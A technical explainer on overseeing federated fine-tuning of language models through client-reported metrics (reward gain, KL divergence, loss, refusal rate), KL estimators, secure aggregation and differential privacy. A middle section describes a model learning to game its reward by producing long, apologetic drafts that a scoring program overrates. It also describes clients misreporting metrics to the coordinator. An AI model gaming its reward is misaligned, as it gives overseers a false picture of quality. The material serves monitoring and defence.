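# Client-reported training metrics and federated analytics as oversight signals

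## What federated fine-tuning hides and what clients can report

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations or devices improve one language model together without pooling their data. Each participant (a client) trains the model on its own records and sends back changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A central coordinator combines the changes and sends out the improved model. The technique comes from federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) traces federated learning to around 2016, when the aim was to train models on phones without copying the phones' data to the cloud.

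The coordinator is responsible for the model but cannot observe its training. It sees neither the prompts that clients train on nor the model's answers to them. It can ask each client for a few summary numbers: the average score of the model's answers, the distance the model has drifted from its starting point, the training loss, and the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. Federated analytics means computing such statistics where the data are stored and giving the analyst only the aggregate. Whether these numbers can replace direct observation depends on what the clients compute and what else the coordinator receives.

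### One training round

Hospitals are the usual example of federated fine-tuning, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on real clinical notes in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*. They tuned models with 8 billion weights to pick out medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs, treating note collections from different institutions as separate sites. The sites exchanged only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. This cut each upload from 8 billion numbers to about 42 million, a reduction of 99.48%. On a collection of intensive-care notes, the federated model reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed items and false finds) of 0.850, slightly below the 0.856 of a model trained on the pooled notes.

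In that supervised training, the model learned from notes that people had already labelled. Suppose instead that five hospitals want an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages, and clinicians at each hospital judge the drafts. One round then runs as follows.

1. **Broadcast.** The coordinator sends the current model to all five hospitals.
2. **Local training.** Each hospital gives the model its own patients' messages and collects the drafts. Clinicians, or a scoring program trained on their judgements, score them. The hospital then adjusts its copy of the model so that high-scoring drafts become more likely, and repeats this for an agreed number of steps.
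3. **Upload.** Each hospital subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended up with, and sends the difference.
4. **Aggregation.** The coordinator averages the five differences and adds the result to the old model:

new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₅Δ₅

Here Δ₁ is the first hospital's difference and w₁ is its weight in the average. The weights are commonly one fifth each or proportional to each hospital's amount of data. Then the next round starts. The messages, drafts and clinicians' scores are all part of step 2, and none of them leaves the hospital.

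### What each client optimises

Step 2 is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It centers on the reward function, a rule that gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score. Sometimes the rule is a simple check, such as whether a sum is correct. For something like bedside manner, developers usually train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, and use the predicted rating as the reward.

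Training on reward alone tends to go wrong, because the reward function only approximates what people want and gets less reliable as answers become stranger. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, normally as it stood before this stage of training. They charge the trained model for moving away from it. The objective is

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

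The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that the reference model would seldom produce. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises this drift. With β at 0.1, a change that raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.70 and increases the KL divergence, measured in nats, by 0.5 is worth making because the objective rises to 0.65. If the same gain in reward increases the KL divergence by 2 nats, the objective falls to 0.50. A reported reward is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding KL divergence.

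Much recent work on reasoning models uses a form of this training called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO gives each answer a relative score by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get relative scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

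The division removes the scale of the rewards, so 0.52, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 also become +1, +1, −1 and −1. This is convenient on one computer but a problem across hospitals. *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small gain on easy prompts at one client can push the shared model as hard as a large gain on difficult prompts at another.

Raw rewards keep their scale, but they are also hard to compare across clients. In *Fed-GRPO*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave each of five clients mathematics problems of a different difficulty level and trained for 12 rounds. Although all five clients started every round from the same model, their mean rewards stayed far apart throughout, and within a single round one client's standard deviation could be four times another's. A hospital may therefore report a low reward only because its patients ask harder questions.

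### Clients with their own reward functions

The hospitals may not even agree on what a good reply is. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, which first circulated in December 2024, built this disagreement into the method. In their design client *k* trains on

R_k = R⁰_k + λH_k

where R⁰_k is a basic reward from the task itself, H_k is the feedback from that client's own people, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. The reward function stays with the client, as do the feedback and the data. Only the weight changes travel.

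Fan and colleagues tested the design twice, both times with simulated feedback. In one test, ten clients learned to predict film ratings, and accuracy rose from about 63% to 78% in five rounds. In the other, which was closer to the hospital case, five clients tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews with a given sentiment. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. Each client's reward combined sentiment and fluency, with a weight on sentiment that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across clients. The average reward across clients rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds in a single run.

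That reward curve deserves some caution as a model for monitoring. It averages rewards from clients that were scoring different things, so a rise of 0.16 doesn't correspond to any single change in quality. The researchers could plot it only because they simulated every client and could read all the rewards. The algorithm as written doesn't return rewards to the coordinator, so if five real hospitals ran it, they would improve a shared model but the coordinator would have no reward curve.

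### How federated analytics began

Google's engineers faced the same gap with Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. They were training models to predict the next word on data they could not see, and they needed to know how well the models worked. *Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) describes their solution, which was to reuse the federated learning system "but without the learning part". Participating phones downloaded a candidate model, compared its predictions with the words people had typed, and uploaded a score without changing the model's weights. Engineers averaged the scores from many phones to learn how well the model worked across the population.

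The method soon spread beyond model testing. Pixel phones can recognise songs playing nearby by matching them against a database on the phone, and Google wanted to know which songs in each regional database phones recognised most often. Several hundred phones at a time computed their recognition rates and encrypted them with secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server decrypt only the total. The first improvement engineers made using these totals raised song recognition by 5% worldwide. So aggregate numbers can be good enough to act on, at least when the question is simple.

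The keyboard case was easier than the hospital case in two ways. Gboard's metric compared the model's predictions with the word the person actually typed next. A hospital's reward function only estimates a draft's quality, and the drafts get better or worse by that estimate during training. Google also wrote the code that computed the metric and shipped it with the model. A hospital runs its own machines, and Daly and colleagues list verifying client-side work among the difficulties federated systems still face.

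Several systems published in 2026 use such reports in the training itself. In Chen and colleagues' design, each client uploads its model and its average reward over the last few local steps, and the coordinator gives more weight to clients whose rewards have improved on their own past. Guo and colleagues weight clients by the standard deviation of their rewards, so if two clients had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1, the first would get 80% of the weight. Their coordinator also averages the reported mean rewards and broadcasts the result, and clients then train harder on prompts whose rewards fall below it. The mean reported by one hospital can therefore change which prompts the other four focus on. GRPO computes these statistics anyway, so reporting them adds almost no overhead.

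In *FedMOA* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), each client splits its reward into components, such as correctness and formatting, and shifts weight between them during training. It uploads the components' names and current weights, but not the rewards themselves. The coordinator infers from a low weight on correctness that the client has nearly finished improving on it, though the weight is itself the result of an inference.

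*FedGRPO* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the arrangement by having the coordinator train its own model. The coordinator sends questions and the model's answers to clients with relevant expertise and gets back only scores. It can read every answer, which would solve much of the oversight problem. But the questions also come from the coordinator, so it learns little about how a model behaves on a hospital's private messages.

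### Four views from the coordinator's side

How much the coordinator can find out for itself, without asking, varies with the way the system moves weights around.

| Arrangement | What reaches the coordinator | What it can test on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual updates visible | Each client's weight changes | Each client's model, and the combined model |
| Only summed updates visible | The total of the weight changes | The combined model |
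| Split learning | Intermediate values and gradients from every training step | Nothing, without the client's layers |
| Adapters kept by the client | The shared weights, if there are any | The shared part alone |

If the coordinator can see individual updates, it can add one hospital's changes to the old model and run the result. It can give that model its own probe prompts, count refusals and measure the KL divergence on those prompts. It still cannot compute the hospital's local reward, which requires both the patients' messages and the hospital's reward function. Access to individual updates also weakens privacy, because a dishonest or compromised coordinator could analyse them to infer details about the people whose data produced them, as Daly and colleagues warn.

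Secure aggregation removes that danger by hiding the individual updates. If the combined model starts refusing harmless questions, the coordinator can detect the change but cannot tell which hospital's training caused it. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general conflict, since the protection that stops the coordinator from inspecting an update also limits its ability to validate what clients share.

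In split learning, the parties divide the model itself. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a three-part version in which the client runs the first part of the model to turn its text into intermediate values (activations), the server runs the middle part, and the client runs the last. Gradients travel back along the same path. The server never receives text, but it does receive every client's activations and gradients at every step, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that both still carry a good deal of sensitive information. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) tested how much the activations reveal when a model is answering prompts, not training. Its attack searches for an input that would produce the activations the server received, and it reconstructed clients' inputs with high fidelity even when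 clients added random noise as a defence. A coordinator could in principle oversee training this way, but no hospital should agree to it, because the coordinator would be recovering the text that the hospitals joined the scheme to protect.

When clients keep all or part of their adapters, the coordinator may never hold the model that patients talk to. A low-rank adapter consists of two matrices, A and B, whose product the client adds to the frozen weights. In FedSA-LoRA, a method Li and colleagues use for comparison, the client sends only A to the coordinator and keeps B, so the coordinator cannot rebuild the client's model. In a stricter version, the client keeps the whole adapter, and the coordinator has no fine-tuned model to run. It then knows only what the hospital reports about the finished assistant, unless the hospital lets it send test prompts.

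The coordinator cannot observe the local reward directly in any of these arrangements. The client computes it on private prompts, often with a private scoring rule, so the coordinator has to rely on the value the client reports.

### Three ways for a reported number to mislead

Suppose one of the five hospitals reports an average reward of 0.71, up from 0.60 the round before. The coordinator could be wrong, for three different reasons, to conclude that the assistant now writes better replies there.

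An honest hospital may still report a **noisy** number. If it scored 50 drafts and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average would shift by about 0.04 from one sample of messages to another by chance. Any noise the hospital adds for privacy adds to this variation. Training also contributes noise. Chen and colleagues average only the last few local steps because rewards in earlier steps often vary a lot as the client's model starts to move away from the shared one.

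The reported reward may also be accurate while the training **games the reward**. For example, the hospital's scoring program may overrate long, apologetic drafts, and the model may have learned to produce them, without anyone at the hospital doing anything wrong. In Yang and colleagues' notation, training optimises the score from the client's evaluator, which only approximates the true usefulness of an answer. The score and the usefulness can differ widely even without gaming. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the formatting part of the reward quickly came close to its maximum while the correctness part stayed low and unsteady. Under their baseline method, a model earned an average reward of 0.90 on grade-school arithmetic problems but got only 73% of them right. A coordinator that received only the average reward would overestimate the model.

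Finally, the hospital may **misreport** by sending 0.71 when the agreed computation gives 0.58. This counts as misreporting whether an outdated script scored the wrong set of messages or an administrator wanted a larger say in the shared model. Designs for federated RLHF have mostly not addressed this possibility. Zhu and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, and call accurate client evaluations a fundamental requirement of their framework. Fan and colleagues leave stronger aggregation methods and formal privacy guarantees to future work. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines federated RLHF, noisy metric collection and misreporting clients, so any claim about the three together has to draw on separate studies.

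Sampling error, reward gaming and misreporting need different remedies. Scoring 5,000 drafts instead of 50 would cut the sampling error in the hospital's average from 0.04 to 0.004. If the reward function overrates apologies, though, the larger sample would only measure the inflated score more precisely. To detect gaming, someone has to judge the drafts by a standard other than the reward the model trained on. A larger sample doesn't help against misreporting either, because the client still chooses which number to send, so the coordinator needs evidence from a source other than the client.

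## Defining the metrics so that clients' numbers can be compared

Two hospitals whose models have drifted equally far could correctly report KL divergences of 0.02 and 10 if one averages the drift over the tokens (words or word fragments) of a draft and the other adds it up. Before the coordinator can look for false reports, it has to define each metric precisely enough that two hospitals with the same data would get the same number, apart from sampling error.

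### What to ask for

A coordinator that holds the combined model can count refusals and measure drift on its own probe prompts, so it needs clients to report only metrics that depend on their private prompts, reference answers or rewards.

In *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), eight clients tuned one model on instructions in eight languages. The server kept a fixed test set of 501 examples per language to judge the shared model. Each client also scored the shared model on its own 1,020 validation examples and uploaded the loss, which the server could not compute.

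Those clients tested the model they had just received, so all eight losses were measured on the same weights. A hospital can also test its own copy after local training, which shows the coordinator what that training did. But results from five hospitals would then come from five different models, and their average isn't the combined model's score. The coordinator may well want results from before and after local training, under separate names.

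### Reward

Because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, a client can change that scale without affecting its training. If a hospital's engineers multiply every score by 10 and add 3, training is unchanged, but the reported average rises from 0.6 to 9. The coordinator therefore has to set one reward range, say 0 to 1, and one version of the scoring program for all clients.

Software can change the scale too. *Training Metrics*, documentation for the reinforcement learning library RLinf, warns that its logged reward is "normalized by episode length, which makes it hard to read as real performance". If the reward for success is 1, a successful 100-step episode would be logged as 0.01 and a successful 50-step episode as 0.02.

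Rewards with several components are also hard to compare when the component weights change during training, as they do in the method of Wang and colleagues. A model that scores 0.4 on correctness and 0.9 on formatting has a reward of 0.65 with equal weights. If the client changes the weights to 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for formatting, the reward drops to 0.50 even though the model hasn't changed. A client can keep adapting the weights for training, but it should report a reward computed with fixed weights or report the components separately.

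Clipping means replacing any score outside the agreed range with the nearest limit. Suppose a bug gives one draft in 100 a score of 50, while the other 99 score 0.6. The average is 1.09 without clipping and 0.604 with it. The hospital has to clip each draft's score before averaging, because clipping the average would give 1, the upper limit. The range also determines how much privacy noise the average will need later. But if good drafts often exceed the upper limit, clipping will hide real improvement, so the hospital should also report the share of scores that hit a limit.

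Even on a fixed scale, the average reward depends on how hard the prompts are. To remove much of this effect, the hospital runs the reference model on the same messages as a baseline, scores both sets of drafts with the same program and reports the difference.

| | Trained model | Reference model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Hospital B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Hospital A has the higher reward, but hospital B's model has improved three times as much by its own scoring rule. Measuring this gain requires a second set of drafts each time the messages change. A hospital's starting reward also limits its gain, so one that starts at 0.95 can't gain more than 0.05.

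The baseline cannot make two different reward functions measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues' results on a mathematics benchmark show how badly a composite reward can track quality. Their method beat the standard one by 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and 0.004 of average reward when all clients used the same reward function. When clients had different data and reward functions, it led by 2.2 points of accuracy and 0.052 of average reward, so the reward difference was 13 times as large for a slightly smaller difference in accuracy.

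Their design assumes that clients working on the same kind of task share at least a correctness component, which is the part the coordinator can sensibly pool. Collecting it takes little extra work because TRL, a widely used training library, already logs the output of each reward function separately, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

Clients that share no component could instead report a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer outscores the reference model's. Changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect the win rate. But a 60% win rate for politeness and a 60% win rate for clinical accuracy measure different things, and their average only shows how well clients are meeting their own goals.

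When one model scores another, changing the scoring model changes the metric. In *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) used an open judge model, JudgeLM-13B, in place of GPT-4 and warned that JudgeLM-13B tends to give higher absolute scores. They had it grade the competing models together and relied on the differences between their scores. A hospital that updates its scoring program should rescore the reference model before it reports another gain.

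Standard deviations also need a definition, particularly if the coordinator uses them to weight clients, as Guo and colleagues do. One page of the TRL documentation defines the logged value as the average standard deviation within groups of answers. Another page from Hugging Face calls it the standard deviation of rewards before group-wise normalization, which a reader could take to mean the standard deviation across the whole batch. If four answers to one prompt all score 1 and four answers to another all score 0, the average standard deviation within groups is 0, but the standard deviation of all eight scores is 0.5.

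### KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the reference model opens half its drafts with an apology and the trained model opens 99% of its drafts with one. For that single choice, KL(trained ‖ reference) is 0.64 nats and KL(reference ‖ trained) is 1.61 nats. The second value is larger because the trained model rarely opens without an apology, which the reference model does half the time. Reinforcement learning usually penalises the first version, often called the reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers. Clients should report that version, since they generate those answers anyway.

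The gap between 0.02 and 10 comes from the unit. A language model chooses each token from a probability distribution that depends on the tokens before it. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives a short proof that the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each position:

KL(whole answers) = Σₜ E[ KL(next-token distributions at position t) ]

The expectation E is taken over earlier tokens sampled from the trained model. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a KL of 10 nats. Both the per-token and per-answer values are useful, but the per-answer value grows with length. If a hospital's drafts lengthen from 250 to 500 tokens, its per-answer KL doubles even when the per-token value stays at 0.02, so the coordinator should also ask for the mean length.

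When averaging per-token values over several answers, a client can also choose to give every answer equal weight or every token equal weight. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes this choice for training losses, and it applies to KL too. For example, if a 100-token answer averages 0.05 nats per token and a 900-token answer averages 0.01, equal weight per answer gives 0.03. Equal weight per token gives 0.014, because the longer answer has nine tenths of the tokens.

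The text used to compute KL also has to be sampled from the model being tested. A hospital might find it convenient to use replies that clinicians wrote, or drafts it saved from an earlier round. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which documents a common estimator, states that the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution under test. On other tokens the estimator still gives a non-negative number, but that number doesn't estimate the KL in either direction, and the error wouldn't be visible in the output.

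A fixed set of texts can still be useful if the client compares full probability distributions. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) computes the exact KL between the tuned and base models' next-token distributions for each example in a reference set, then averages the results. The texts stay the same between checkpoints, so a change in the average comes from the model. However, the average describes drift on those texts and could miss a change that appears only in the model's own long answers, so it needs its own name in the report.

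Clients must also agree on the reference model. If a hospital uses the model it received at the start of each round, its KL returns to zero every round and may stay small while the shared model gradually moves away from its original behaviour. The coordinator should name one fixed version for all clients to use as the reference in every round. With low-rank adapters this needn't take much memory, since the client can switch off the accumulated adapter to recover the base model, as that study did.

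Finally, a missing KL value does not mean that the KL is zero. TRL records KL only when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is non-zero, and Hugging Face publishes one training recipe with β at 0.001 and another with β at 0. A client that follows the second recipe has no penalty keeping its model near the reference and no KL column in its log. The coordinator therefore has to ask clients to measure KL whether or not they apply the penalty.

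### Estimating KL from sampled answers

Nobody can compute the exact divergence between whole answers, because the sum runs over every possible answer. Clients have to estimate it from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out three estimators that researchers still use. Each takes an answer or token sampled from the trained model and computes the ratio

r = probability under the reference model ÷ probability under the trained model

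Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with known divergence. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation for a single sample, as multiples of the true divergence.

| Estimator | Formula | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
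| k2 | (log r)² / 2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The choice between k1 and k3 matters much more when drift is small. If the true KL is 0.005, a client would need 40,000 samples with k1, but only about 200 with k3, to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true value. If the true KL is 0.5, it would need 400 with k1 and about 290 with k3.

The k1 average can be negative, although the true KL never is. Clients should report negative averages unchanged, because replacing them with zero would bias the pooled result upward. With 100 samples and a true KL of 0.005, for example, k1 averages with negatives replaced by zero would have a mean of about 0.007.

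The k2 estimator is never negative, but its bias is a bigger problem for a coordinator than for a single laboratory. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) found that squared estimates had a lower error than k1 at small sample sizes but a higher one at large sizes, where the bias dominated. Averaging over many clients, like taking a large sample, shrinks the random errors but doesn't remove a shared bias. If every client overestimates by 25%, so does the average.

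That seems to leave k3, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes as the most common choice because it is unbiased and never negative. But bell curves with small shifts are an easy test. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and measured its drift on 512 prompts, applying the estimators to whole reviews. With one sampled review per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

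The problem came from rare negative reviews, which the original model had often written and the tuned model almost never did. If the reference model gives such a review 1,000 times the probability that the trained model gives it, that review adds about 992 to the k3 total and −6.9 to the k1 total. In theory k3 is unbiased here too, and Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. Many training programs instead apply k3 to each token and add up the results. This is a different calculation, and the ratio for a single token is usually less extreme, so a client that reports only "we used k3" hasn't specified which calculation it ran.

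Amini and colleagues propose a better method for clients that can read the model's full output. At each position in a sampled answer, the client computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, then sums these values over the answer. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. The estimate is unbiased and can't go negative, and in the film review test it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. With that reduction, a hospital could match the precision of k1 using about half as many drafts.

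*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found no measurable gain from this estimator that would justify its complexity, but it used the estimator for training, whereas monitoring benefits directly from a more precise number. Clients that lack the resources to use the full vocabulary can use the Top-k KL from *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) as an intermediate option. It handles a selected set of tokens directly and estimates the tail from a sampled token.

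An estimator that works well for reporting may still fail as a training penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models on mathematics problems with k1 and k3 placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. Placing k1 in the loss does not, on average, restrain drift at any β, because its expected gradient is zero, and it made several runs unstable. Placing k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and the former gave better models. Two hospitals could therefore use the same β and report KL in the same way while training under very different constraints. The coordinator needs to know how each client applies the penalty as well as how it measures drift.

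### Loss

In supervised tuning, the loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the replies that people wrote. It is usually the average negative log-probability per token, so a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical token probability of e⁻², or about 14%. For a given set of replies, a lower loss is better. Clients should compute it on held-out examples, because a model can lower its loss on training examples by memorising them. They also have to agree whether to count the tokens of the patient's message or only those of the reply.

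A coordinator still can't rank clients by the level of their loss. In Sant and colleagues' experiment, clients whose languages were rare in the model's original training data had higher validation losses throughout, though all clients improved at a similar rate. Flagging the client with the highest loss would have meant flagging it because of its language. It is fairer to compare how much each client's loss has changed from its own starting value.

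Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to favour the preferred one. For a single pair,

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer])

where σ is the logistic function, and each gain is the rise in the answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Before training both gains are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Only the difference between the gains matters afterwards. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected answer's falls by 25, then with β at 0.1 the loss drops to 0.127, even though the model has become less likely to write the answer people preferred. With β at 0.01 the same model would have a loss of 0.598. Losses from clients with different β values don't belong in one average.

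In GRPO the loss is close to useless as a measure of quality. The relative scores in each group add up to zero, so when a client makes one update per batch and weights answers equally, the reward part of the loss cancels out and leaves only β times the KL. This regularly confuses users. In a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, one user reported a training loss stuck at zero with a nonzero reward and gradient. A reply pointed out that the KL had risen from about 0.0004 to 0.0006 and that the model was training. With β at 0.04, a KL of 0.0006 gives a loss of 0.000024, which prints as zero to four decimal places. Under these settings the loss rises as the model learns and moves away from the reference, and a falling loss can mean that the model is moving back.

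*FlashREINFORCE* shows that weighting every token equally breaks the cancellation and makes the loss depend on length. Suppose a good answer has 100 tokens and a relative score of +1, and a bad one has 300 tokens and a score of −1. The reward part of the loss is (300 − 100) / 400, or 0.5. If the bad answer shrinks to 100 tokens and its score stays at −1, the reward part falls to zero.

Some clients switch from one kind of loss to another during training. In *Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (Ma, Cheng and Xu, 2026), clients tuned image classifiers first with a supervised loss and then with a GRPO-style one. A single chart labelled "loss" would join two unrelated curves at the switch.

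During GRPO, the coordinator would learn more from the share of prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, since these prompts contribute no reward signal. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* documents this metric for image-generation models and treats a share that stays above one half as a sign that rewards have saturated or the tasks have the wrong difficulty.

### Refusal rate

To count refusals, someone has to decide what a refusal is. The easiest method is a keyword search for stock phrases, which Spadea and Seneviratne used to score their models on AdvBench, a set of adversarial prompts for testing safety. In a hospital, a search for "I'm sorry" would also count as a refusal a reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear that the pain is worse" and then gives good advice.

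Wrongly flagged replies can outnumber actual refusals. Suppose the model refuses 5% of messages and a search for refusals finds 90% of them. If the search also wrongly flags 3% of the other replies, the reported refusal rate is 7.4%. At a palliative care unit where the search wrongly flags 10%, the same model appears to refuse 14% of messages. All hospitals should run the same classifier, and clinicians at each one should label a few hundred drafts to measure how often it errs there. The hospitals also need a rule for counting partial refusals, such as a reply that explains a drug's side effects but declines to discuss the dose.

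The refusal rate also depends on the prompts. Suppose the model refuses 2% of routine messages and 40% of messages about high doses of medicines. If 10% of a month's messages concern high doses, the overall rate is 5.8%. If that share rises to 30%, the overall rate rises to 13.4%, even though the model hasn't changed.

The overall rate can even rise while the rate in each category falls. If training cuts refusals to 1.5% of routine messages and 35% of high-dose messages while the mix shifts as before, the hospital would report a rise from 5.8% to 11.6%. Reporting each category separately and combining the rates with fixed weights avoids this problem. With the original 90:10 mix as the weights, the new rate is 4.9%.

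Reward, KL and loss also depend on the prompt mix, as the refusal rate does, so all four metrics should be broken down by prompt category. For refusals, the categories also separate desirable refusals from undesirable ones, because a high rate is good on requests for help with self-harm but bad on requests for appointment times.

Reporting metrics for narrow categories carries a privacy risk. If only three patients asked about overdoses, a rate for that category reveals information about those three people. GovTech's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends checking whether reported metrics reveal information about very small groups. Requiring a minimum count per category helps protect privacy and also makes the rates more precise. With only 20 messages and a true rate of 40%, for example, the standard error would be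 11 percentage points.

### A sample reporting specification

The specification below applies these choices to the five hospitals. The sample counts and limits are illustrative, and a real project would set them after a pilot. Every hospital tests the shared model as received, before local training.

| Metric | Unit | Prompt set | Estimator | Clipping range | Sample count | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
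| Reward gain | Points on a 0–1 scale, by component | Random patient messages from the past month | Shared model's mean score minus reference model's, same messages and scorer | Each score to 0–1 | 1,000 messages, one draft per model | Shared model, round 12; reference 1.0; scorer 3 |
| KL(trained ‖ reference) | Nats per draft, plus mean draft length | Same messages | Exact next-token KL, summed over each of the shared model's drafts | Each draft's total to 0–50 | 1,000 drafts | Shared model, round 12; reference 1.0 |
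| Validation loss | Nats per token | Held-out messages with clinicians' replies | Mean negative log-probability of reply tokens, equal weight per reply | Each reply's mean to 0–10 | 500 replies | Shared model, round 12 |
| Refusal rate | Percent, by category | Messages sampled within agreed categories | Share that the common classifier marks as refusals | None (each value is 0 or 1) | 400 messages per category | Shared model, round 12; classifier 2 |

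If the difference in score between the two models' drafts has a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring the reward gain on 1,000 messages gives a standard error just under 0.01. Measuring the refusal rate on 400 messages gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if the true rate is 5% and 2.4 points if it is 40%.

The hospitals also need common generation settings, such as the maximum draft length and the temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of each token. The safest way to keep these settings and the metric definitions the same at every hospital is to distribute the specification as code. GovTech advises teams to define each training task in a configuration file instead of ad hoc scripts, and to record the code version and training configuration alongside the model version. The file should also require clients to send "not computed" when they lack a value, so that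 nobody mistakes a missing value for a zero.

Specifications will change as hospitals fix bugs and improve their classifiers. When they do, each hospital should run the old and new versions once on the same model and messages. If the refusal rate is 6% under the old classifier and 9% under the new one, the coordinator knows that the classifier caused the 3-point difference and can start a new series with the new version.

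## Collecting metrics without seeing any one client's report

Even when all five hospitals count refusals the same way, they may not want to show the coordinator their counts. A hospital whose assistant refuses twice as many messages as the others might fear for its reputation. A count for a narrow category can also reveal something about the few patients in it. Secure aggregation protects each hospital's count by revealing only the total, while differential privacy protects individual patients by adding random noise.

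### Hiding counts in a total

Suppose three of the hospitals each test 400 messages and count 20, 35 and 12 refusals. Each pair of hospitals agrees in advance on a secret random number, or mask. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. All sums wrap around at 1,000, so 999 plus 1 is 0.

| Hospital | Refusals | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | + 417 (with B) + 268 (with C) | 705 |
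| B | 35 | − 417 (with A) + 903 (with C) | 521 |
| C | 12 | − 268 (with A) − 903 (with B) | 841 |
| Total | 67 | 0 | 67 |

The three numbers sent add up to 2,067, which wraps around to 67. The coordinator can't infer anything about hospital A's count from 705 alone, because A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 999. But B and C could reveal A's count by telling the coordinator their own.

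The coordinator needs only totals to compute most of the metrics in the hospitals' specification. It divides 67 refusals by 1,200 messages to get a rate of 5.6%, and it can compute a standard deviation if hospitals also submit sums of squares. A hospital can submit a reward gain of 0.060 as the whole number 60. Medians are harder to compute because each hospital would have to submit a separate count for every band of scores.

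If C's computer fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, A's and B's numbers add up to 226 instead of 55, because the masks they shared with C no longer cancel. Clients prepare for such failures with Shamir secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of pieces restores it and fewer reveal nothing. *LightSecAgg* (2021) gives a three-client example in which any two pieces are enough. With the same threshold, A and B could help the coordinator restore C's masks, subtract the leftover 171 and get 55.

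C might only have been slow, though. If its 841 arrives after the coordinator has restored C's masks, the coordinator can remove them and read C's count of 12. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask. The other clients hand over their pieces of a client's pairwise secrets if it dropped out, or their pieces of its private mask if it reported, but never both for the same client.

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) counts five exchanges of messages in the original secure aggregation protocol, from publishing keys to removing the masks. Clients abandon the attempt if too few of them remain. Hospital servers can manage this, but phones often lose their connections, and *LightSecAgg* identifies rebuilding masks for missing clients as a major bottleneck when there are many users.

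### What a total can still reveal

Masking doesn't help if someone can work out a count by comparing totals. Suppose the five hospitals' refusals add up to 95, and a rerun on the same model and messages without one hospital gives 83, so that hospital had 12 refusals. Subtraction can also expose a single patient when two totals cover the same messages except for one.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from such comparisons. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. In the definition that Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) use in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

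P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

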